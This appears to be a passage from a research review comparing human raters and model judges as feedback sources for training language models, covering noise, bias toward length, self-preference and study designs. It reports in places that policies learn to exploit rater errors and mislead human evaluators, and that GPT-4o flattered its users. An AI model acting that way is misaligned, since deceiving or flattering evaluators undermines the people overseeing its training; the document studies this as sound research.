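In the 2023 *AlpacaFarm* measurements, a single GPT-4 judge was less than a third as inconsistent as human crowdworkers. That judge ran at a setting that removes most random variation, so other model judges may be less consistent.

GPT-4's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' majority 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker's did (66%). A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, and mistakes it repeats do not average out in training as random ones tend to.

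Human errors can be systematic, though. Most of Wen and colleagues' evaluators became worse together, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem. Groups of annotators can also apply different standards. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators rated pairs as tied for naturalness 2.5% of the time in Hindi and 95.1% in French. The answers they compared differed between languages, but a gap that large probably reflects how the annotators understood the question.

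Pooling model judges has similar limits. In *AlpacaFarm*, most of the variation within the simulated pool came from the underlying model rather than the prompt, so giving one model ten prompts is far from having ten independent raters. In *PRIMEAPE*, majority votes among several judges did no better than the best single judge. *Play Favorites* found that model judges agreed more with people on the qualities where people agreed more with one another. Disagreement between a person and a model judge may therefore be due to an unclear question as much as a faulty judge.

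The evidence supports a difference in noise between human raters and model judges. Human raters share some errors with one another, as model judges do, and no study here measures which group shares more.

### How often a policy can query its rater

A policy usually gets far more feedback from a model judge than from people. Dubois, Li and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human verdicts, while the same number from simulated raters would have cost about $60. The reward model then scored all of the roughly 200,000 answers in a full PPO run, and people saw none of them. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, judges directly scored more than a million answers.

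More queries give a policy more chances to find a rare error in its rater. With human feedback, the policy queries a reward model instead of people, and some of the reward model's errors will not fool a person. This argument suggests that people are harder to exploit, but testing it would require giving people and judges the same number of queries, and Wen and colleagues have shown that a policy can learn to mislead people it has never queried.

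### Checking facts and noticing tricks

Human raters and model judges both often miss factual errors, and both do better when they have to work harder on an answer. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions. Zhou's judge caught far more wrong solutions when it had to produce its own answer first. Effort seems to matter at least as much as whether the rater is a person or a model. *Style Over Substance* is the only study here that directly compares the two on factual errors, and its crowdworkers did no better than the model judges.

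Another advantage often claimed for people is that they can recognise a trick and stop rewarding it. A fixed model judge will reward it every time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) rates "bias awareness" as high for people and limited for model judges, but this rating is an entry in a table of general trade-offs, not a measurement.

The supporting evidence is mostly anecdotal. GPT-4o's users recognised the flattery within days, but OpenAI acted because they complained, and there is no sign that the thumbs-up ratings stopped favouring it. In the GRPO experiment with a small generative reward model, human raters marked down the policy that wrote as much as the limit allowed, so people do object to obvious padding. The tricks in Wen and colleagues' study were less obvious, and evaluators paid to find errors still missed them.

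Developers can also change a judge after they notice a trick, though new instructions did not help Liu, Yu and colleagues' gold-standard judge.

Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether experience helps human raters. They could have people rate several batches of answers in which the same misleading technique keeps recurring, and reveal the correct verdicts after each batch. If experience helped, these raters would accept fewer wrong answers in later batches than newcomers would. They could also give a model judge the same corrections in its prompt.

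### Tastes that judges inherited from people

Developers train many assistant models to satisfy human preferences, and they use the same kind of model as judges. A judge's bias toward long answers may therefore come from a human preference for them that it learned in training. If so, people would be the original source of the drift toward longer answers, even in a training run that used no human ratings.

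A statistical method from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, helps to separate the two. It treats a judge's underlying score as a rescaled version of the human score, plus an adjustment for features on which the two differ:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

Here β measures how closely the judge's scores follow human raters' scores, and γ measures how much extra credit the judge gives for a feature such as length.

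Suppose that people add 0.2 to the score of a long answer regardless of quality, that β is 1, and that γ is 0.1. The judge then gives long answers a total bonus of 0.3. This is 0.1 more than people give, but a policy trained on the judge responds to the whole 0.3. If γ were zero, a comparison with human raters would show no bias, and the policy would still drift toward long answers.

The method needs people and a judge to rate the same answers. It can test whether each γ differs from zero, but not whether the human score is itself biased. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that removing the effect of a feature that both people and judges value can make a judge agree less with people. Controlling for length moved the win rates for GPT-4's concise and detailed answers away from the human verdicts in this way.

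In most of the training runs, the policy's answers grew longer, but people and model judges both tend to prefer longer answers, so the growth can't be attributed to a bias specific to model judges. Only the excess over human preference might be specific to them, such as the stronger preference for length that *PRIMEAPE* found in ten judges, or the preference for markdown that Soumik found in four.

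To measure the effect of a judge's bias beyond that of human raters, researchers could train one policy on human verdicts and another on the judge's verdicts about the same pairs. They would have to match the two sets for noise, because *AlpacaFarm* shows that noise alone can change the outcome. The difference in drift would then reflect the judge's extra bias, since the tastes it shares with humans would affect both policies equally. Building the judge from a model without preference training would remove one way it could inherit human tastes, but it could still pick them up from the human-written text it learned from.

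### Preferences without a clear human counterpart

Self-preference and family preference are easier to attribute to model judges. *PRIMEAPE* examined 12 pairings of a judge with a related model. In nine of them, the judge favored the related model's answers more than both human annotators and unrelated judges did. The preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness.

Human raters have no model family and normally haven't written any of the answers they rate. They may favour writing that resembles their own, but people write differently, so these preferences should partly cancel across a group. When a single model judge scores every answer in a training run, there are no other raters to offset its preferences. The closest human parallel to preference leakage would be annotators who write the example answers for SFT and later rate a policy trained on those answers.

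The animal preferences in the subliminal-learning experiments also have no clear human counterpart, because the student learned them from a model's probabilities, and people do not assign such probabilities.

Researchers can test for these biases by using a policy trained on human verdicts as a control. If this policy and one trained on a judge's verdicts start from the same model, and only the judge-trained policy's text becomes more predictable under that judge, inherited human taste is unlikely to explain the difference. In Li and colleagues' DPO experiment, a third policy trained on human verdicts about the same pairs would have shown whether training on GPT-4o's or Gemini's verdicts moved a policy closer to that judge's style than training on human verdicts did.
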